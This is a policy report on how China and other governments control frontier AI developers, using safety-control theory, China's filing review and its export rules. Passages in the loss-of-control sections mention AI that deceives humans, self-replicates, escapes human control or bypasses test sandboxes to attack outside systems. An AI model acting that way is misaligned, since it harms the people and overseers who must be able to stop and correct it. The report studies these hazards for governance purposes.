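# How the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China Control Frontier AI Developers

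## Regulators as controllers, and the kinds of evidence about them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek's chatbot, at or near the limit of what any developer can build at the time. Few companies have the money and the chips to train one. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and in China DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Mistral AI, in Paris, comes closest in the European Union. Google DeepMind is based in the United Kingdom but belongs to the American company Alphabet.

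Governments fear different things from frontier AI models. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, escape its operators' control, or spread statements that a ruling party has banned. In response, the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China have each set up their own authorities, duties and penalties for developers.

### Which models count, and when a government can act

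Legislators who want to regulate frontier models have to define them, preferably before anyone builds them. They usually do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties begin. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations and California set its at 10^26, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would pass the EU threshold in under twelve days and California's in a little under four months.

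Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before a training run starts, and an outsider can check it roughly against the size of the data centre. But it measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. Better algorithms and data achieve the same ability with fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or make a finished model more capable by giving it tools and more time to work on each problem. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a small model that is dangerous and catch a large one that is not.

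Once a model falls under the rules, a government can act at four stages. During training, it can restrict the supply of chips or require notice of a large run. The second stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model before its public release. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) treats this stage as a hazard in its own right, because an AI agent that can change a company's code and infrastructure can do serious harm without a public launch. At release, the government can require a licence, a registration or a test. After release, it has to rely on incident reports, fines and orders to change or withdraw the product.

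Engineers call it feedforward control when a controller acts early, on a forecast, and feedback control when it acts later, on what it has observed. A licensing office uses feedforward control, since it has to judge a model before many people have tried to misuse it. An office that waits for incidents knows much more but can prevent less of the harm.

### Safety as a problem of control

Safety engineering provides a common vocabulary for comparing the four systems. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to explaining accidents as chains of broken parts. She pointed to losses in which every component had worked as designed, such as that of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software mistook sensor noise for the touchdown signal and shut off the descent engines. On her account,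 somebody has to keep a hazardous activity within limits, and an accident happens when the controls fail to hold it there.

A controller, which may be a device, a manager or a ministry, needs four things. It needs a goal, which in safety work is a safety constraint, a condition that has to stay true. It needs an actuator, a means of changing what happens, and a sensor, a means of finding out what is happening. It also needs a process model, a picture of how the activity behaves, to make use of the sensor's readings. A thermostat has all four, and its process model can be as small as the current and desired temperatures. An AI regulator's actuators include licences, fines and withdrawal orders, and its sensors include filings, tests, inspections and incident reports. A compute threshold amounts to a process model whose only variable is compute.

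Controllers form a hierarchy, which Leveson calls a safety control structure. A legislature sets limits on agencies, agencies on companies, company managers on engineers, and engineers on the system. Information travels back up through test reports, audits and hearings, or through accidents when those fail.

Her scheme does not test whether a constraint is a good one. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for the hazard analysis that grew out of the theory, derives constraints by inverting hazards, so "aircraft come too close" becomes "aircraft must keep their distance". The analyst may count almost any loss as a hazard, including the failure of a mission. The scheme therefore fits an authority that regards political dissent as the hazard as well as it fits one that regards nerve gas as the hazard, and a tight control structure may enforce the wrong constraints.

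The theory also does not require a strong state. Leveson (2016) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that responsibility must be distributed sensibly, and that company managers are best placed to carry most of it because they directly control design and operation. In aviation, manufacturers do most of the safety work and the federal regulator checks that they have done it. Government has to step in where companies cannot or will not do their part. Much of the disagreement over AI regulation is about whether AI companies can and will do theirs.

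Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Take an order to suspend a chatbot.

1. The controller does not give the order, and the hazard continues.
2. The controller gives the order, and the order itself creates a hazard, say by driving users to an unguarded copy of the same model.
3. The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence. An authority might publicise a flaw before the developer has closed it.
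4. The order stops too soon or lasts too long. An authority might lift the suspension before anybody has tested the repair. This fault belongs only to actions that continue over time, as a suspension does and a single fine does not.

Many of these errors come from a process model that no longer matches the world. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* ordered the ship to sail, wrongly believing its doors were closed. A regulator whose picture of AI is two years old is in a similar position, even if it has competent staff and wide powers.

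Delays make such mismatches worse. Leveson distinguishes the delay before an actuator responds, the delay before the activity changes, and the delay before a sensor reports. Delays between the levels of a hierarchy can be very long, since official standards may take years to write and can lag behind the technology when they appear. Faster measurements are also often less accurate. A water utility can measure residual chlorine quickly, while laboratory analysis of samples is slower but more accurate, and a careful operator uses both. An AI authority faces much the same choice between automated test questions and a months-long study by specialists.

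The common remedy for delay is to delegate decisions to the people nearest the activity, who see trouble first. For AI, that means the developer. But the developer also earns money from carrying on. The thermostat analogy fails here because a developer, unlike a boiler, can lobby, sue and choose what to report, and a regulator gets its information largely through the company it supervises.

### Withdrawing a released model

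Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which it approved in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck announced a trial in which patients on Vioxx had twice the cardiovascular risk of patients on an older drug, and argued that the older drug must have been protecting the heart. The next month the FDA recommended an animal study, which nobody carried out. It warned Merck in September 2001 to stop misleading doctors, and had a caution added to the label in April 2002. It never ordered a placebo-controlled trial to settle whether Vioxx caused the heart attacks. Merck itself withdrew the drug in September 2004, four and a half years after announcing the trial.

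When the researcher Matthieu Couturier traced each safety duty in the Vioxx case to the body that held it, he found no obvious gaps. The FDA, the manufacturers and the doctors were all supposed to watch for side effects. The problem was in the feedback loops between them. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, 11 percent of Merck's revenue, which gave the company a strong reason to resist a recall, and sales paid for marketing that produced more sales. Reports of harm were supposed to counter this, but they arrived after doctors had written millions of prescriptions.

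Suppose a security researcher finds, two months after a chatbot's release, that a certain phrasing gets it to explain how to make a nerve agent. The researcher may tell the developer, the authority, a newspaper or nobody. If only the developer hears, an authority that would want the chatbot withdrawn depends on a legal duty to report and on the developer's judgment that the duty covers this case. The sensor can therefore fail before any official has made a mistake.

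If the report does arrive, the authority has to verify it, which requires access to the right version of the model, someone who can judge the chemistry, and a way to repeat the result. By then the developer may have blocked only the phrasing in the report and declared the matter closed. If the authority believes this while twenty other phrasings still work, it has a false process model and will probably do nothing.

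Someone must then decide whether to order a withdrawal, and must have the legal power to do so, which is separate from the power to ask questions or impose a fine. The company usually has a right to reply and may go to court. Officials will also hear from businesses that have built products on the model. The order may be hard to enforce if the company is abroad with no local office, or if it closes its own website while cloud companies continue to sell access.

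Even when a developer obeys an order, the order may not have its intended effect. An authority that accepts a company's letter of compliance has only indirect evidence, as operators did at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. They commanded a valve to move and saw a signal that appeared to confirm it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with suitable hardware run it, an order can take down the official download page but not the copies on other people's machines. Control after release is mostly too late for such a model, so an authority has to enforce its requirements earlier.

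In an invented example, the report takes 10 days to reach the authority, the investigation takes 30, the company's reply takes 14 and the switch-off takes 2, for a total of 56 days. A law that required instant compliance would save 2 days. A power to suspend first and hear the company afterwards would save 14, and a standing team of testers who already had access to the model might save more. A harsher final order would make little difference to speed in this example, although a heavy penalty may well make the developer report sooner.

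### Five questions for each government

The withdrawal example could fail at any of several points, and each corresponds to something one can ask of a real authority.

1. What must not happen? This is the safety constraint, and governments differ on it more than their shared talk of "AI safety" suggests.
2. What can the authority see? It may receive documents, run its own tests, enter premises or read the news.
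3. What can it order? Advice, a fine, a refusal to allow release and a forced withdrawal are actuators of very different strength.
4. At which stage can it act: training, internal use, release or afterwards?
5. How fast can it go from a first sign of trouble to a changed product?

The answers depend on one another. Even an authority with drastic powers acts blindly or not at all if it has no sensors, and if it has excellent tests but no powers it can only persuade, though persuasion sometimes works. The *STPA Handbook* also notes a trade-off between forms of organisation. Several controllers who can each act directly on the same process react quickly but may all assume that another is dealing with a problem, while a single chain of command makes responsibility clear but tends to be slower.

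### What each kind of evidence can show

Legal texts are the best source for what an authority may demand, of whom and from what date, but they do not show whether it uses those powers. Leveson and Thomas warn readers of their diagrams that a control structure "does not assume obedience", and the same caution applies to statutes. Some laws have no staff to enforce them, and some powers need a further regulation that nobody has written.

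A regulator's record of investigations, refusals, fines and withdrawals is closer to practice than the statute book. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024), a workshop presentation, draws on the 2018 Hackitt report, a British review of building safety, for the finding that regulators often did not pursue enforcement where it was needed, and that when they did, the penalties were too small to deter. But a short record does not by itself show weakness, because companies may obey a strong regulator before it has to act, or an official may settle the matter in a phone call that leaves no public trace. The FDA issued no withdrawal order for Vioxx, for example, and that fact alone cannot distinguish an agency that let the drug stay on sale from one whose pressure made an order unnecessary. The missing studies point to the former, but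 seeing this requires knowledge of the case.

A shared event, an incident that several governments face in the same weeks, allows a fairer comparison because the trigger is the same. Researchers can see who asked for information, who gave orders and how many days each took. The conditions are never quite equal, though. The company may have its headquarters under one government and only customers under another, and an authority that stays silent may know less or have less at stake. One event is also a very small sample.

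Tests of models measure the result that control is supposed to produce, such as whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. They are poor evidence of why it refuses, since a developer may train for refusal out of fear of the regulator or of bad publicity, or to please its customers. Counts of safety documents have a similar limit. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together the control structure of a generic frontier developer from published safety frameworks, enacted law and other public material. For four control actions, including the authority to pause or restrict a model and the reporting of incidents, they found nobody named as responsible. They acknowledge that companies may have assigned these tasks internally without disclosing it. The finding does show a gap in disclosure, and an outside regulator who relies on the same documents would not know who is responsible either.

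Scholarly argument, unlike the other kinds of evidence, can explain why a structure should work or fail and predict what will happen under new conditions. But it depends on the assumptions of the analyst who draws the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using their methods and the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. An argument carries more weight if the record of use or the next incident could contradict it.

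## China's written rules on algorithm filing and content security review

China has no general AI statute. Its controls over frontier developers grew out of rules on online content, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is still the lead authority. Since 2022 the CAC has extended the same few duties, mainly to register, assess and label, from news feeds to chatbots. These duties depend on a service's audience, and the rules contain no compute threshold, so a start-up's small chatbot goes through the same kind of review as the country's largest model if both are open to the public.

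### The layers of rules, 2022 to 2026

The provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover the software that decides what people see in a news feed, a video app or a search engine. They introduced filing, which requires services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" to register their algorithms with the authorities. That phrase is broad enough to cover most services that large numbers of people use to get information or exchange views. The operator must enter the algorithm's type, its purpose and a self-assessment in an online register within ten working days of opening the service. Filing is therefore a form of feedback control, because officials first see the file after the service is running.

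The provisions on deep synthesis followed in January 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for software that generates or alters text, voices, faces, video and virtual scenes, including deepfakes. The provisions extended the filing duty to this software and required labels on output that could mislead the public.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), usually called the Interim Measures in English, set rules specifically for generative AI services such as chatbots. Seven authorities, including the planning agency and the police ministry, issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, pictures, audio or video to the public in China. Providers must train on data from lawful sources, keep banned content out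 of answers, and act promptly when they find any. Article 17 also requires services that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms.

Labelling became a separate system in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Notice on Promulgation of the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated or Composed Content* (2025). Explicit labels are notices that a person can see or hear, such as a caption on a video. Implicit labels are stored in a file's metadata and contain the provider's name or code and a serial number. Platforms must check the metadata of posts and mark content as generated if the metadata shows it, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if they merely detect traces of AI. App stores must check an AI app's labelling material before listing it. Providers may give users a copy without the explicit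 label on request, but must then keep a log for at least six months. Officials can trace a harmful item to the company whose model produced it unless someone has removed the metadata, which the Measures forbid. Article 12 also requires companies to submit their labelling material when they apply for filing.

Chinese ministries made all of these rules. The legislature, whose laws rank above ministry rules, added AI to the Cybersecurity Law only with effect from 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 commits the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It puts no duty on any company. Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing whose article appears in translation in Cowhig (2026), *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, reads it as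 confirming in statute what the ministries had already worked out in scattered regulations. That seems right. Article 20 gives the CAC a higher authority to cite, but an official could hardly refuse to approve a chatbot under that article alone.

Since July 2026, further rules have covered human-like interaction, meaning services that imitate a person, such as companion chatbots. The draft that the CAC published for comment in December 2025 dealt largely with users becoming emotionally dependent on these services, a risk that earlier rules had touched on only for minors.

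### Filing a chatbot, step by step

A company in China that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own language model must complete two filings. The first is the online algorithm filing, which dates from 2022 and mostly involves completing forms. The second, which practitioners call generative AI filing or large-model filing, is the main hurdle because the company needs it before launch. The Interim Measures do not describe this procedure in detail, so much of it is set out in forms and guidance from the CAC and its provincial offices.

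The company starts with the security assessment that Article 17 requires. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the benchmark, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as the standard for this assessment. Under its rules, the company may assess itself or hire an outside agency. Either way, the assessor marks each requirement as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence or reasons.

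If the company assesses itself, at least three people must sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part. The legal representative may sign in two capacities. A Chinese official who finds a false statement therefore knows whom to contact, unlike an outsider reading the developers' documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied.

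The company then submits the report to the provincial office of the CAC, in this case Zhejiang's, along with its user agreement, rules for workers who label training data, blocked keyword list and test questions. The provincial office examines the file and can question the model through test accounts. If satisfied, it passes the application to the central CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and issues the filing number.

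A company that builds an application on somebody else's model normally needs only a lighter registration at provincial level, but TC260 required it to choose a foundation model that the authorities had already registered. The review of one large model thus controls many products built on it. This takes fewer officials, but an error in that review does more damage.

An office can refuse an application without a formal decision by returning the file with objections, and the company then fixes the model or the paperwork and applies again. The company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until it receives a filing number. The 2022 provisions give officials 30 working days to register an algorithm or explain why they will not, but the Interim Measures set no such limit for reviewing a generative model. In principle, a company could challenge a refusal in court like any other official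 act, but it would be suing the authority whose approval it still needs. The CAC therefore has strong control over releases, because it can prevent one without proving any harm, and delay hurts the applicant more than the office.

Once the chatbot is open to the public, the company has to monitor what users type, keep enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and run a complaints channel. After an important update, it must repeat the safety assessment in-house. The standards do not require it to send each new assessment to the CAC, so the CAC's information about a model that changes every few weeks can go out of date between filings.

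### The numbers in the assessment

A national standard replaced TC260's document on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) keeps its predecessor's title and nearly all its numbers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it, as did the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry.

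The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and update it at least monthly. It must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords and update it at least weekly. To test refusals, the developer must build two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one with questions the model must refuse and the other with questions it must answer.

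Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the developer samples the source and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It samples again after collection, with the same limit. If it uses foreign data, it has to combine foreign and domestic sources in reasonable proportion. Finally, it filters everything and samples what is left, separately for text, images, audio and video.

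Here is how the Hangzhou company's invented model might do on the numerical tests.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text, checked by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% clean | 3,880 clean (97%) | pass |
| Training text, checked by software | 10% of all text | at least 98% clean | 98.4% clean | pass |
| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | 934 clean (93.4%) | pass |
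| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% clean | 951 clean (95.1%) | pass |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | pass |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | fail |

The model fails because it refuses too many legitimate questions. A model has to meet every condition under output safety, so the last row makes the whole item non-compliant. Suppose the company loosens the filter, and the model now refuses only 12 of the 300 legitimate questions but also only 282 of the 300 forbidden ones. It then fails the other test, because 94 percent is too low a refusal rate for forbidden questions. To pass both tests, the model has to tell the two kinds of question apart, which takes more work than adjusting a threshold.

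The questions that a model must answer include at least 20 each on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused every political question would therefore fail, because it has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

A failed item does not automatically end the application; the officials who read the report decide the outcome. Under TC260's rules, the report would conclude that the model "partially" meets the requirements, and the company would explain what it had tried and how it planned to comply, or show that another measure achieved the same effect. The 2025 standard has no equivalent of these reporting rules, though the filing forms may preserve them.

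The tests are also less strict than they look because the 90 percent pass mark for answers applies to all 31 risks combined. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 400 on political content, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 200 of them. A model that answered half of those badly and everything else well would still score about 90 percent. It would probably fail the separate refusal test, but no similar test covers the risks outside the first two groups.

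An applicant can also pass by chance. A model that refuses 94 percent of forbidden questions overall has slightly more than a one in four chance of reaching 95 percent on a sample of 300. With three fresh samples, it has about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once, and the standard sets no limit on attempts. The standard also does not require developers to keep training questions separate from test questions, and it recommends using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing again. A good score on the developer's own bank is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle questions the developer has not thought of, and the tests that officials run themselves carry more weight.

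The numbers also have limited legal force. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, only the technical standard on labelling is mandatory, while the one on generative AI safety is "recommended". The safety standard's main text contains the 90 percent mark and the 5 percent limit on data sources, but the refusal rates, the size of the question banks and the sampling of training data are in an appendix for reference. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete. In practice, though, the standard is hard to ignore because the officials who issue filing numbers assess filings against it.

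### Which harms the review covers

Article 4 of the Interim Measures lists what a provider must prevent, starting with politics. Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and generate nothing that incites subversion of state power or separatism, harms the national image, or spreads terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography or harmful falsehoods. The article then covers, in order, discrimination; intellectual property and unfair competition; other people's health, reputation and privacy; and transparency and accuracy. The five groups of risk in the 2025 standard follow the same order, and the minimum number of tests falls as the list goes on.

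| Group of risks | Number of risks | Test questions per risk | Banned keywords per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 | 20 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | none required | none required |
| Rights of other people | 7 | 20 | none required | none required |
| Accuracy and reliability in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | none required | none required |

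These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the developer chooses the subjects of the other 870. A company worried about weapons could use those 870 for chemistry, but no clause requires it to.

The list draws on categories that officials developed for posts and videos and now use to review chatbots. TC260 took its term for barred training data, "illegal and unhealthy information", from the CAC's older rules for online platforms, which name 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared a draft of the list with those rules and found that the two generally align, although neither fully reproduces the other.

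Those categories suit AI that publishes content much better than AI that acts or teaches. TC260 did address those other dangers in one passage of its 2024 text, telling providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to attend to the risk that people might use it to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The passage came with no risk category, test question or pass mark, so assessors had nothing to measure. The 2025 standard dropped it.

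An assessor could file a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent under harm to the health of others, promotion of terrorism, or the catch-all category of content that other laws prohibit, so the review does not permit them. But the standard does not require any questions about nerve agents, and a model that gave a correct recipe to anyone who phrased the request cleverly could pass every test in the table above. The same is true of help with breaking into computer networks. Self-replication and escape from human control fit none of the categories, because they are actions and the review samples only what a system writes.

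### Guidance and plans on loss of control

Chinese officials have addressed these dangers in documents with less force than a filing. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces this concern to the AI Safety Governance Framework, published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, replicates itself and seeks power in competition with humans. The expanded version of September 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. A later commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

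The Framework is guidance, so a company that ignores its pages on self-replication does not lose its filing number for doing so. The drafters have identified the hazard but have not yet given any regulator a means of controlling it.

Rules for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, go further. In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users are to keep the final say over its decisions. These duties are general and set no numerical thresholds. The Standard (2026), which printed a longer version of the Reuters report, adds that work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety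 research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. If it includes tests that developers must pass, it would fill much of the gap in the filing review.

A new test from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is unlikely to fill this gap. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark. It will combine automated stress tests with human judgment to assess content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same counts as in the national standard, which the centre helped draft. It will most likely measure the existing list of risks better. If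 outsiders set the questions, that would be an improvement, because developers would no longer write their own tests. But the six announced dimensions do not include offensive cyber skills, weapons knowledge or autonomy.

*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Xinhua, 2026) attributes that figure to a vice minister of industry, who gave it in August 2026 while also describing the use of AI in design, production and quality inspection. Many of these standards presumably have little to do with frontier models, so the total doesn't show how well such models are covered.

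On 3 November 2026, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said it was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models over their whole life cycle, along with safety standards and ethical guidance. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese news report, attributes the announcement to the official Wang Ruomeng. The rules would extend from data to computing power and require developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The agency also promised transition periods, regular reviews of outdated clauses and "sandboxes" in which companies in a given sector can experiment under looser rules.

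Two of these plans would change the control structure. A duty to disclose incidents would inform the state of events other than forbidden content. Rules on computing power could apply to a model during training, before any chatbot exists. Both are still plans, and their force will depend on whether they become law or recommended standards. In August a foreign ministry official had said the broader AI legislation was still under research.

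### What Article 2 leaves out

The second paragraph of Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The exemption is reasonable because the Measures are meant to encourage innovation as well as control it, and a laboratory could hardly work if it had to register each experiment. The rules also exist to control what the public reads, and the public does not see an internal model's output.

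The exemption is still large. It keeps training and internal use, two of the four stages at which a government can act, out of the review. The standard does require checks on training data, but only when a developer decides to launch, and they cover the content of the data, not the model's abilities. A Chinese developer could train the country's most capable model and use it as an agent on its own code and servers for a year without having to file with the CAC. The same is true of a model that the company offers only abroad. Cybersecurity and data laws still apply, and the party-state has other means of control, such as export controls and shareholdings, but officials do not review the model itself.

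The Measures seem not to cover models sold to businesses for internal use, since the public does not use them. It is less clear whether they cover a developer that publishes model weights. The standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface, and posting a file for download involves neither. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on those weights needs approval, but someone who runs them privately or outside China does not.

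The Article 2 exemption matters more now than it did in 2023, when the feared harm was what a chatbot might tell the public. On 1 September 2026, The Standard reported, senior CAC official Wang Lihong warned of frontier models that bypass sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test them, and attack real systems outside. A model can do that before its release, while its developer is still exempt from filing. To supervise such a model, the CAC would need a trigger other than an offer to the public, such as training compute, measured ability or access to outside networks. The Interim Measures contain none of these.

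Chinese authorities have shown that they can write rules for the research stage. On 30 November 2026 the science ministry released ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots. According to the Global Times article *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, robots must remain under human supervision at all times, and people must be able to pause or terminate them. Developers of highly autonomous robots must define when a human has to confirm an action, and must monitor whether the robot's learning weakens that oversight. The guidelines apply only to robots, so no equivalent covers the research stage of a language model that runs as an agent inside its developer's own network.

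## How the Chinese party-state directs AI companies

The filing review does not cover a model that a Chinese company keeps in-house or offers only abroad, but the party-state has other ways to influence the company. The Communist Party has organisations inside private firms, and state funds own small stakes in some of these firms. Officials can summon executives, stop them from travelling, undo a sale and decide who gets public money. They can use these methods at any stage, including training, without first showing that a model has broken a rule.

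They also leave few public records. Most known cases come from news reports that rely on unnamed sources, and the companies rarely confirm them. Export control is the exception, because in October 2026 the Commerce Ministry published a detailed list of the AI technologies it wants to keep in China or license for export.

### Party committees and one-percent stakes

China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members. In a private company, the party organisation has no statutory power over products. Its members are employees, often senior ones, through whom the party can learn what the company is doing and tell it what the party wants.

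ByteDance, which now makes the Doubao chatbot, already had a party committee when the broadcasting regulator called in its managers over vulgar content in April 2018. Within a week, the regulator ordered the company to close its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, for good. The founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology the next day, promising to strengthen party work in the company and to raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Because the order came from the regulator, the case does not show that a party committee can stop a product by itself.

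A state shareholder has a firmer legal position. The press uses "golden share" for a stake of about 1 percent that comes with the right to name a director. Reuters reported in August 2021 that state-backed investors, including a fund set up by the CAC, had taken such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar purchase in an Alibaba media subsidiary. A director sees internal papers and can object before the company decides, so the stake lets the state both monitor the company and influence it. But both purchases came before either company had released a chatbot, and both involved businesses that dealt in news or video, so they are good evidence of control over content but weaker evidence of control over how a laboratory trains its models.

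### Summonses and travel

Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials who find a serious risk can summon a company's legal representative and demand that the company fix it. A summons requires almost no state resources and no court involvement, and it takes effect within days. The executive knows that fines or a suspension may follow.

Officials also hold quieter meetings, which can be hard to tell from consultation. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) described talks between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models and toughening penalties for the theft of AI technology. No rule followed for three months, but the companies then knew what officials were considering.

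The Chinese authorities limit travel by people who know how to build AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that they had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The next month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding the passports of some staff. The report does not establish that an official ordered this, since any employer might do it to protect valuable secrets. The state's role is clearer in the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had told its two co-founders not to leave China while officials reviewed the company's sale to the American company Meta.

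### Acquisitions and public computing

Manus had already moved from China to Singapore when it signed that sale in December 2025. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026), the Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal, the planning agency then led a security review, and the deal was reversed. Moving its legal home had not put the company beyond the Chinese state's reach. However, the state acted only after the contract was signed, and a reversal returns the shares but not whatever the buyer's engineers have learned in the meantime.

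The party-state also uses public money to influence AI companies, though this works more slowly. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was less than 30 percent complete. The Financial Times reported the same month that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that ran on domestic chips. American export controls had already limited which chips Chinese companies could buy. These funding conditions influence which hardware developers train on and how much computing they can afford, but they involve no test of what the resulting models can do.

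### Announcement 48

The written export rules cover the technology in more detail. China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed 40 additions in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), known in English as Announcement 48. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts 6 bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

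Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), a law firm's briefing, goes through them. The proposed bans cover:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to evade detection, above set performance levels, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- high-performance AI agents for use in those same sensitive settings;
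- models offered as services after training on China's "core data", the most closely guarded class in its data law;
- certain systems for checking whether media are authentic, when they serve to manage the risks of sending Chinese network data abroad.

The licence entries are broader and include AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, agents that plan tasks and use tools, some chip designs, software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and translation between Chinese and minority languages. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, also needs a licence. No licence is needed if such data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training set and the developer meets further conditions, for example that the model does not reproduce the data.

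The ministry's stated reason is safety. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a spokesperson's warning that non-state actors could use AI-written malicious code against sensitive systems, and the ministry's aim of keeping AI under human control. Safety explains the ban on malicious code and perhaps the one on agents, but not the entries on memory chips or translation software. ChinaTalk sorts the entries into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security, and notes that Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as part of state security in a 2020 speech. The state therefore wants to keep a commercial lead and guard its own monitoring tools as well as prevent cyberattacks. None of the AI entries that Akin lists covers a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, although the biomedicine section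 would ban the export of methods for making pathogens more dangerous.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and it must include exports that it has begun but not finished. It has to register if it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
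- passes ownership or control of technology in China to a foreign party, as Manus did;
- does anything else that the ministry later specifies.

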